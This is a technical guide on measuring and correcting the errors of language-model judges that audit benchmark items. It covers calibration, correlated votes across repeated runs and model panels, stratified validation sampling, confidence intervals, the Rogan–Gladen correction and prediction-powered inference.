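| Remedy | Task | Recall | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the reference fix and tests | Issue texts of coding tasks | 10% → 24% | 1% → 5% |
| Describe good work first | Records of web agents | 47% → 71% | 10% → 16% |
| Veto by four of 14 judges instead of a majority | Comments on student programs | 19% → 31% | not reported → 4.5% |
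| Ask for an explanation and a fix | Short programs, GPT-4o | 98% → 100% | 26% → 73% |
| Also run the proposed fix | Short programs, GPT-4o | 100% → 98% | 71% → 23% |

(The last two rows come from separate runs, which is why 73% becomes 71%.)

Suppose the same changes occurred on a benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 defects. Hiding the reference fix would find about 8 more defects and add about 35 false flags. Describing good work first would find 14 more defects and add 56 false flags. Both would add about four false flags for each extra defect found, which a reviewer could probably accept. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix would find one or two more defects and add over 400 false flags.

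Running the model's proposed fix removes most of those false flags. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra generated ones. If the original passes, and the fix either behaves identically or fails, the filter overturns the model's rejection. But the benchmark's tests also define which programs are correct, so the filter partly relies on the answer, and in this form it can't check the tests themselves. The equivalent check for an over-strict test is to run an alternative solution, as Zhang and colleagues did.

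The effect of requesting a counterexample is less clear when no code is run. The prompts for SPICE and for Aggarwal and Hu's judge both include this request, but neither team compared the same prompt with and without it. Jin and Chen's results suggest that the request could make some models invent faults.

Having the judge describe good work before grading may be safer, because a similar method also helped judges that were too strict. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested three models that listed what a program must do before checking the code against the list. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, they wrongly rejected fewer correct programs than when asked for a verdict alone. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, the rate of wrong rejections fell from 48% to 28%. The study used only correct programs,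 so it can't show whether the judges missed more bugs. To try the method on test suites, one could have the judge list the cases a good suite should cover before it sees the tests, then measure how well it judges suites with known gaps.

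## Confidence scores, repeated runs and panels of models

None of these remedies removes all of a judge's errors, so a reviewer needs a way to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The easiest signs to check are a low confidence score, a verdict that changes when the judge runs again, and disagreement between models.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. An overconfident judge is right less often than its confidence implies, as in this hypothetical set of 200 verdicts:

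| Average stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 80% | 15 points |
| 85% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 15 points |
| 65% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each row:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in row / all verdicts) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 5 = 13.5 points.

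A judge can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. If 6% of items are defective, a judge that passes every item with 94% confidence is perfectly calibrated but finds none of the defects. It is therefore useful to measure the AUROC as well, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 50% when confidence doesn't help to find errors.

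Calibration also depends on the prevalence of defects. Suppose a judge has 80% recall and a 10% false-flag rate, and outputs 89% confidence for each of its flags. This confidence is accurate on a validation set in which half the items are defective, because 89% of the flags are right. On a benchmark in which 6% of the items are defective, only 34% of the flags are right, so the confidence is 55 points too high.

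### Where the number comes from

A confidence score can come from four places:

- **Words.** The judge writes a number next to its verdict.
- **Token probabilities.** Before a model writes "yes" or "no", it computes a probability for each, and the higher one serves as the confidence.
- **Repeated runs.** If eight of ten runs flag an item, the confidence is 80%.
- **Several models.** The share of models that give the same verdict serves as the confidence.

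*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. For GPT-4o, the ECE was 39 points with stated confidence, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with ten repeated runs, so changing the method didn't remove the overconfidence. With stated confidence, the best of the 14 models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had an ECE of about 12 points. Some of the worst figures may be inflated. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, when guessing should give 50%, which suggests that the scoring also counted something else as an error, perhaps a verdict that changed with the order of the answers.

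### Confident mistakes

Token probabilities are a weak guide when models judge code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two open models whether their own programs were correct, and checked the one-word verdicts by running tests. The AUROC of the verdict's probability was 67% on one benchmark and 55% on another for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and 57% and 60% for gpt-oss-20b. Neither model could reason before answering, which reduced gpt-oss's accuracy somewhat, so a judge that writes out its analysis may do better.

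Judges that state their confidence in words tend to use only the top of the scale. In *More with Less* (2026), a model checked 999 translated scientific programs. Its median confidence was 95%, and it gave less than 80% to only 57 programs. The study concludes that people could feasibly spot-check the uncertain ones, but that would leave the other 942 unread, and the confidence figures don't show how many of those 942 verdicts were wrong. BenchGuard's uncalibrated confidence labels pose the same problem.

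Even an inflated confidence score can be useful if it is lower when the judge is wrong. *Learning From Developers* (2026) examined 80 judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash about patches to Linux. The model's average confidence was 93 out of 100 when it was right and 80 when it was wrong. Keeping only the judgements with confidence above 90 raised its agreement with people to a kappa of 0.81. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 1.00, which suggests that only about 30 judgements were left.

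There is much more data on JEV, a decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had it choose the better of two answers or decide whether evidence supported an answer. The table compares it with GPT-6 on the same 4,850 items (the middle rows follow from the published totals):

| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV correct | GPT-6 correct |
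|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 214 | 55% | 70% |
| 60% to just under 90% | 892 | 71% | 76% |
| 90% to just under 100% | 1,412 | 90% | 89% |
| 100% | 2,332 | 98% | 98% |

JEV did worse than GPT-6 only where JEV's confidence was below 90%. This suggests a cascade that accepts JEV's confident verdicts and sends the other pairs to the more expensive GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new pairs, at 41% of the cost. It sent 25% of ordinary pairs to GPT-6, but 65% of those from JudgeBench, where judging often requires working through mathematics or code. Judging test suites involves similar work, so a cascade would probably save less there.

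Some of the confident answers marked as mistakes were correct. A person rechecked 26 evidence questions that both models had apparently got wrong, and in 24 of them the evidence contradicted the benchmark's label. Reading the items on which confident judges disagree with the answer key is therefore a useful way to audit it.

A judge can be highly confident and still be misled by presentation. Among verdicts that JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. On general responses without a reference, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right 54 to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91 to 96%.

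*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested eight decision models on pairs of answers to everyday requests. Their calibration errors ranged from 7 to 25 points. The worst-calibrated model, Solar Decide, had an average confidence of 90% but was right 67% of the time. Better-calibrated models were no less biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42% and changed even confident verdicts.

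Correcting the scores with a formula fitted to a few labelled items can make them worse. Li and colleagues tried this separately on three tasks. On new items from the same tasks, the correction improved JEV's probabilities in one task and worsened them in the other two.

### What a forced yes or no hides

A judge that can only output "sound" or "defective" gives the same label whether its confidence is 51% or 99%. An "uncertain" option keeps information about confidence, but the judge's error rates then depend on how one counts the uncertain items.

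The judge in the earlier example finds 48 of 60 defective items and wrongly flags 94 of 940 sound ones. If it were also allowed to answer "uncertain", it might do so for 130 items, 16 of them defective. It would then flag 40 defective and 30 sound items, and pass 4 defective and 796 sound ones.

| Treatment of uncertain items | Recall | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| No such option | 80% (48/60) | 10% (94/940) |
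| Leave them out | 91% (40/44) | 4% (30/826) |
| Count them as passes | 67% (40/60) | 3% (30/940) |
| Count them as flags | 93% (56/60) | 15% (144/940) |

The second row looks best only because it omits the hardest items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also excludes abstentions and failed calls from its judges' scores, whereas Li and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error. Comparing two judges therefore requires checking how many items each one skipped.

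The last row assumes that a person reads every flagged or uncertain item. The reviewer reads 200 items instead of 142 and finds 56 defects instead of 48. Whether a real judge would do as well depends on which items it marks as uncertain. If it chose the 130 uncertain items at random, only about 8 would be defective.

### Running the same judge again

A second run shows whether a verdict is stable but not whether it is right, because a judge that misreads a test will often misread it again. Two of the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, Kev 4B and Clef Flash, repeated nearly all their verdicts on the everyday requests when run again, but were right only about 65% of the time.

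In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One or two runs per model were enough for a reproducible score. But the strictest model's average score was 219 points below the most lenient model's, and averaging more runs would not remove that gap.

Variation between runs is also an imperfect sign of a judge's uncertainty. Much of it comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In Sunkavalli's study, temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the model. Lowering it can make a judge look more certain without changing its judgement.

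A judge's verdicts can be stable because it overlooks things. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered texts, some in ways that should affect the verdict and others in ways that should not. Judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. A judge that passed every test suite would score perfectly on the first measure, because its verdict would never change.

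### The jury study and the effective number of votes

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measures how much a majority vote over repeated runs adds. Each jury was one model judging each pair of answers several times at a fairly high temperature. On LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult pairs, the errors of two runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the runs are always right or wrong together.

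A short calculation shows what such votes are worth. Record each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of one vote and ρ the correlation between any two. The sum of *n* votes has *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

variance = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* independent votes has a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

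*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.95 are equivalent to 5 / 4.8 = 1.04 independent votes, and with ρ = 0.69 they are equivalent to 1.33. More runs hardly help, because the effective number of independent votes, *m*, can never exceed 1/ρ.

The effect on accuracy is just as small. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues' formula for correlated votes gives 81% with ρ = 0.69 and 80% with ρ = 0.95. Its predictions for their juries were typically within one percentage point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 8 or 9 points. Their own example is less clear, because the smallest Qwen3 model went from 46% with one vote to 48% with five, but a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with independent votes.

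### Panels of different models

Different models' mistakes are less correlated than those of one model run repeatedly, but they are still far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%, while nine independent votes would have been right on about 94%.

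All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A unanimous verdict is better evidence than a split one, but it can still be wrong. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 items with the clearest human majority, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

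Kohli tried several ways to make the panel more useful. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the effective number of votes at about 2.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped either.

Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation between judges, but much of it remains. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Some of those judges differed only in their prompts, which probably explains the higher correlation within families.

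In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language models' errors overlapped most with JEV's where JEV was most confident, which is where a second opinion would be most valuable. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident mistakes, but would have repeated only about half if their errors had been independent of JEV's. Passing doubtful verdicts to these models saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

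### Majority, unanimity or any flag

The next table compares ways of combining the votes of three judges, each with 80% recall and a 10% false-flag rate. It assumes that the judges all give the same verdict on a share ρ of the items and vote independently on the rest. Each cell gives the panel's recall, then its false-flag rate.

| Flag the item if | Independent | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
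| At least two judges flag it | 90%, 3% | 86%, 6% | 80%, 10% |
| All three flag it | 51%, 0.1% | 63%, 4% | 79%, 10% |
| Any judge flags it | 99%, 27% | 92%, 20% | 81%, 11% |

When judges are independent, a majority vote improves recall and reduces false flags compared with a single judge. Requiring a unanimous vote reduces false flags but lowers recall, while flagging an item whenever any judge flags it raises recall but adds false flags. When the judges are highly correlated (ρ = 0.95), the voting rule makes little difference because the panel behaves like a single judge.

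The middle column is close to what Kohli measured for different models. On 1,000 items with 60 defects, it gives these results:

| Rule | Defects found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 48 | 94 |
| Majority | 51 | 53 |
| Unanimity | 38 | 38 |
| Any flag | 55 | 190 |

The best rule depends on what happens to a flagged item. The any-flag rule may be worth the extra work if a person will read the item. If a program will delete it, unanimity protects more sound items, though it leaves 22 of the 60 defects in the benchmark. Real judges also differ in strictness, which can leave a rule with no effect, as happened with unanimity on Aggarwal and Hu's final validation set.

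### A new model version is a new judge

Error rates and thresholds apply only to the model version they were measured on. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.53 and 0.51). Correlation doesn't reveal such a shift because it doesn't depend on how strict a judge is overall. On the 0–3 scale for test suites, a proportional shift would be 0.4 points, enough to switch many borderline suites between a pass and a flag.

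A newer version of a model isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax releases and found no reliable improvement from one to the next on any of the three datasets they used for this comparison.

The remedy is to keep a fixed set of labelled items and run every new version on it before using its verdicts. Sunkavalli calculated that grading 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, while the smallest, 19 points, would need about 100 essays. A flag carries much less information than a score out of 1,000, so checking a judge of benchmark items would take a larger set. Rerunning the set is also worthwhile when the provider hasn't announced a change. Seven of JEV's 350 JudgeBench verdicts changed between two rounds of the study by Li and colleagues, and one of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable before Sunkavalli's study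 was finished.

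## How to sample, measure and correct a judge's errors

A fixed set of labelled items is useful only if it resembles the benchmark and people labelled it without seeing the judge's answers. Many of the validation sets described so far fail one of these conditions. Some contain only clear cases, some contain only flagged items, and in some the reviewers saw the judge's answer first.

### Why reviewing the flags is not enough

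Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 10% of them defective, and a lenient judge has 25% recall and a 4% false-flag rate, roughly the rates Jain and colleagues measured.

| | Truly defective | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 25 | 36 | 61 |
| Judge passes | 75 | 864 | 939 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 889 items, an accuracy of 89%. But only 25 of the 61 items it flags are defective, a precision of 41%, and it misses three quarters of the defects.

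If a team reviews only the 61 flagged items, it will learn that 25 of them are defective, but not how many defects the judge missed. The result would be the same if those 25 were the only defects in the benchmark and the judge's recall were 100%. To measure recall, the team has to read unflagged items too.

Suppose the team reviews all 61 flagged items and a random 200 of the 939 unflagged ones, and finds 16 defects among the 200. Each unflagged item it reviewed stands for 939 / 200 = 4.7 items, so the 16 defects stand for about 75. In general, the weight of a reviewed item is the size of its group divided by the number reviewed from that group. Leaving out the weights gives badly wrong results:

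| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 16% | 10% |
| Recall | 61% | 25% |
| False-flag rate | 16% | 4% |

This stratified sample can have more than two groups. Both of the models that Aggarwal and Hu used flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, only one flagged another 87, and neither flagged the remaining 296. Reviewing 60 tasks from each group, with weights of 1.95, 1.45 and 4.93, would measure the judge on the borderline tasks that their validation left out.

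### A validation procedure

1. Write down what counts as a defect, with an example on each side of the line. Without a definition, reviewers apply different standards and readers can misinterpret the labels, as when later papers took OpenAI's rating of over-strict tests for a measure of coverage.
2. Set some items aside for developing the prompt, and never count them in the results. A prompt that works well on the items its authors studied may simply fit those items. Near-copies and items with a common source should stay together, or the test will partly repeat the development set.
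3. Freeze the prompt, the model version and the treatment of "uncertain" answers, and set targets for recall and the false-flag rate. This stops the team from choosing whichever version or threshold happens to look best. If it changes the prompt after seeing the results, it needs new test items.
4. Run the judge on the rest of the benchmark, and draw random samples of flagged and unflagged items. Random selection brings in the borderline cases that hand-picked sets omit.
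5. Mix the samples and give each item to at least two reviewers, who don't know the judge's verdict or which group the item came from. They should describe any defect in writing, because a bare "yes" can't be compared with the judge's explanation.
6. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, such as a third reviewer's decision, and keep the original votes. The rule affects the result, since taking the most severe label produces more "defects" than taking the majority. The votes show how far to trust the labels.
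7. Credit the judge with finding a defect only if it names the same root cause as the reviewers, since acting on a flag with the wrong cause leaves the real defect in the item. BenchGuard's one-fix test can settle whether two descriptions match.
8. Report the counts behind every percentage, an interval for each, and how the team chose the items. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, adds that a report should state whether its headline rate is raw or corrected, and which sources of chance the interval covers.

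### Intervals and sample sizes

For a share *p* of *n* items, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Aggarwal and Hu used it for their final test. Their recall of 100 out of 112 has an interval of 82% to 94%, and their false-flag rate of 4 out of 94 has one of 2% to 10%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly for small counts. It would put the lower limit for 4 out of 94 at 0.2%, and for 0 out of 94 it would give an interval of zero width, as if the judge could never raise a false flag.

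In the example with the lenient judge, 16 defects among 200 unflagged items give an interval of 5% to 13%. The judge therefore missed about 47 to 118 defects, and its recall is between 17% and 35%. If the team had reviewed only 50 unflagged items and found 4 defects, the range for recall would have been 12% to 46%.

When reviewers find no defects in a random sample of *n* items, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the share of defective items. If that share is *p*, the chance of seeing no defects in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/n. After 60 clean items, up to 5% of the unflagged items could still be defective, or 47 of the 939 here. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean items.

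A recall estimate becomes more precise only as the sample includes more defective items. If recall is around 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 defective items. If 10% of the benchmark is defective, a simple random sample would need about 610 items to contain that many. Defects that were planted deliberately or already found and fixed take less work to collect, but they may be easier or harder to spot than those still in the benchmark, so recall on them should be reported separately.

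These formulas also assume that items are independent. Twenty tasks from one project may share one fault, and a judge that misses it in one task will probably miss it in all of them. The usual remedy is to resample whole projects instead of single tasks when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with the 82 papers in its study.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

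The flag rate and the prevalence have a simple relation, because the judge flags some of the defective items and some of the sound ones:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-flag rate

Collecting the terms with prevalence gives

flag rate − false-flag rate = prevalence × (recall − false-flag rate)

and therefore

prevalence = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

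Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model judges.

Aggarwal and Hu's judge flagged 23.4% of SWE-bench Verified as over-strict. With the recall of 89.3% and false-flag rate of 4.3% from their validation, the corrected figure is

(23.4 − 4.3) / (89.3 − 4.3) = 22.5%

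It is close to the raw figure because the errors nearly cancel. The judge would have missed about 12 over-strict tasks and wrongly flagged about 17 sound ones. However, that recall comes from clear cases. If recall on ordinary tasks were 60%, the same flag rate would imply

(23.4 − 4.3) / (60 − 4.3) = 34%

The judge would then have missed about 69 over-strict tasks. Deciding between 22.5% and 34% would take a review of unflagged tasks, since no statistical formula can determine which is right.

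The corrected figure also needs a wider interval than the raw one, because the error rates are estimates too. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for this uncertainty. Here it runs from about 16% to 28%, compared with 20% to 27% for the raw flag rate. In their test on human preferences between chatbot answers, such intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

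The same paper shows how to divide the labelling effort. When both error rates are low, the interval is shortest if

sound items / defective items ≈ (1 / flag rate − 1) × √(false-flag rate / miss rate)

where the miss rate is 1 − recall. For Aggarwal and Hu's judge this comes to about two sound items for every defective one, whereas their test set had slightly more defective items than sound ones. The better ratio would have narrowed the interval only a little, but it shows that checking sound items is not a waste of effort. Most items in a benchmark are sound, so a small error in the false-flag rate affects many of them.

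### Weak judges and borrowed error rates

The correction becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false-flag rate. For the lenient judge above, the gap is only 21 points, and the correct calculation is (6.1 − 4) / 21 = 10%. If the team had measured the false-flag rate as 5% instead of 4%, the result would have been 5.5%, and at 3% it would have been 14%. The same one-point error would move the SWE-bench Verified estimate by only about a point.

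If the flag rate is below the false-flag rate, the corrected prevalence is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the correction to estimate how many pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and replaced negative estimates with zero. Zero is a possible prevalence, but a negative estimate usually means that the judge can't measure anything so rare.

A second danger is using error rates measured on one collection to correct results from another. The two collections can have different shares of defects, but the correction assumes that the judge has the same recall and false-flag rate on both. Fiedler tested violations of this assumption using judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's,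 and the correction with shared error rates wrongly put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded a tie. On mathematics, the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ clearly, but the correction still made a near-tie look like a conclusive lead for Qwen.

The SWE-bench Pro figures from Aggarwal and Hu have the same weakness, because their judge's false-flag rate on Pro is unknown. The judge had a 35% flag rate and 78% recall on Pro. Using its false-flag rate from SWE-bench Verified gives a corrected prevalence of 42%, but a false-flag rate of 15% on Pro would give 32%. The regression that Jain and colleagues fitted for lenient judges also relies on stable error rates.

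### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates by taking the reviewed items from the benchmark itself. It starts from the judge's flag rate and adds the average mistake found in a random sample:

prevalence = flag rate + (missed defects − false flags) / items reviewed

The lenient judge flags 6.1% of items. If reviewers read 200 random items and find 15 missed defects and 7 false flags, the corrected estimate of the defect rate is 6.1% + (15 − 7)/200 = 10.1%.

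The sample must be random, or weighted to represent the benchmark. With a validation set of 100 defective and 100 sound items, the same judge would miss 75 defects and raise 4 false flags, and the formula would give a defect rate of 6.1% + 71/200 = 42%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10%, because it uses the error rates within each class. So the safer method depends on how the labelled items were chosen.

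A refinement called PPI++ adds a factor λ that controls how much the judge counts:

prevalence = defective share of the sample + λ × (flag rate of the benchmark − flag rate of the sample)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as before. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be in large samples, if the reviewed items are a random subset. The paper also proves that even the simple version is more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

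The next table applies their formulas to 200 random reviews on a very large benchmark. It shows the standard error of the estimated prevalence, in percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

| Method | Lenient judge, 10% defective | Aggarwal and Hu's judge, 22.5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels alone | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 | 1.7 |
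| PPI++ | 2.0 | 1.6 |

With the good judge, 200 reviews give a more precise estimate than 600 reviews alone. The lenient judge adds almost nothing, and two of the three methods that use it do worse than ignoring it. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they compared seven judges with human preferences between chatbot answers. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was not more precise than using the human labels directly for any of the seven. Their formula implies that a judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-flag rate improves on the labels only if between 17% and 83% of the items are defective.

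### The alternative annotator test

Sometimes the aim is to use a judge in place of one of several reviewers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for this. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 random items:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, compare how well that person and the judge match the others.
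2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for making several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

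In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) used the test to choose judges for law exam answers, after two authors with doctoral-level legal training had refined the prompt. Only proprietary models and very large open reasoning models passed on their own. Two other open models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, passed as a pair when the team took the lower of their scores.

On a benchmark with few defects, the basic test can approve a useless judge. Suppose three engineers review 100 items and all agree that 6 are defective. A judge that labels every item sound ties with each engineer on 94 items and loses on 6, so its share is 0.94 and the engineer's is 1.00. The gap of 0.06 is within the allowance of 0.2, so the judge passes even though it finds none of the defects (a recall of zero). Calderon and colleagues describe this problem and propose weighting each item by how rare its majority label is.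 The 6 defective items together then count as much as the 94 sound ones, so the judge's share drops to 0.5 and it fails.

The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which large projects rarely manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three people's labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for chance. Alpha corrects for common labels, so in the example above it would drop from 1 to 0.48, and the judge that passes everything would fail.

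About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets, judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 cases. On one dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2, because random answers can pass once alpha drops to about 0.1. OpenAI's annotators were just above the 0.2 limit on issue texts. Both tests also treat the shared human view as correct. A judge that overlooks the same weak tests as the engineers will pass, so neither test can replace running faulty code.

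### Items with more than one defensible rating

Some disagreements between reviewers have no right answer. A reviewer may think a test for the exact text "0-0-0" is too strict but accept that a colleague could reasonably call it fair. A form that allows only "sound" or "defective" doesn't record that both answers are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable.

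Suppose that of 100 items, 70 are clearly sound, 10 are clearly defective and 20 are debatable. When forced to choose, the reviewers label 4 of the debatable items defective and the judge labels 16. The reviewers' defect rate is then 14% and the judge's is 26%, even though all of the judge's answers are reasonable. Both corrections described above would move the judge's figure to 14%, but this only reproduces how the reviewers happen to decide debatable items. Reporting that 10% of the items are clearly defective and another 20% are debatable is more informative.

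The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and 9 models. In that study, a judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform 31% worse than one chosen using the fuller ratings.

Nearly all existing labels are forced choices, in which a rater picks one answer even if several are reasonable. Converting them into sets of reasonable answers requires assuming that all raters make mistakes equally often and that they choose between reasonable answers in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful for a mixed group of engineers. Asking reviewers to tick all reasonable answers from the start avoids the second. The team must still make a policy choice about how many reviewers have to consider an item defective for it to count as defective.

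### Errors in the human labels

Reviewers' mistakes can make a good judge look poor. Suppose reviewers find 80% of the 100 defects in a benchmark of 1,000 items and wrongly mark 5% of the 900 sound items. They label 125 items defective, 80 of them correctly. A perfect judge would flag the 100 real defects but match only 80 of the 125 labels, so its measured recall would be 64%. Correcting the judge's flag rate with these labels would give a prevalence of 12.5%, the share the reviewers labeled defective, instead of the true 10%.

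If the judge and the reviewers miss the same defects, the judge's measured recall is instead too high, because the defective items count as sound ones that it correctly passed.

Teams often try to improve the labels by rechecking the items on which the judge and reviewers disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the items on which both agree, because rechecking only disagreements misses the mistakes both made and so can only raise agreement. Planting a few known defects among the reviewers' items gives a rough measure of their recall. For disputes about code, running a mutant or an alternative solution is better than taking another vote.

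Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first may accept a plausible explanation, or stop looking once they have confirmed one defect. None of the audits described here measured this effect, and OpenAI hasn't published the first assessments that could show it for SWE-bench Pro.

Reviewers should therefore record one verdict before reading the judge's explanation and another after. The first verdicts give an independent measure of the judge. The second may be more accurate, since a judge sometimes points out a real defect that everyone missed. If reviewers nearly always change their minds to agree with the judge, someone who hasn't seen the explanation should check some of those changes. Showing the judge's verdict to a random half of the reviewers from the start would directly measure how much it influences them.

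### Matching the check to the use

If people will read every flagged item, even the lenient judge is useful. Its 61 flags contain 25 defects, or one for every 2.4 items read, compared with one for every ten items picked at random. Reviewing about 50 flags is enough to see whether a judge saves time. This doesn't require measuring the judge's recall, as long as nobody treats the unflagged items as sound.

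Deleting flagged items automatically requires much stronger evidence. The lenient judge would remove 36 sound items along with the 25 defective ones, reducing the defective share of the benchmark only from 10% to 8%. Based on its validation figures, Aggarwal and Hu's judge would do far better on SWE-bench Verified, reducing the share of over-strict tasks from 22.5% to about 3% while removing 17 sound tasks. Before deleting anything, a team should check the upper limit of the false-flag rate, which for this judge is 10%. It should also compare models' scores after the deletion with their scores after the same number of items are deleted at random, as Tang and Qu did, because a judge may remove sound items that models often get wrong.

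A published defect rate needs the strictest check because readers can't correct it themselves. It should be based on a random sample from the same benchmark, including unflagged items, labeled without the judge's help. Without such a sample, the estimate should be published with its assumptions. For example, the estimated rate of over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified is 22.5% (interval 16% to 28%) if the judge does as well on ordinary tasks as on clear ones, and 34% if its recall is 60%.
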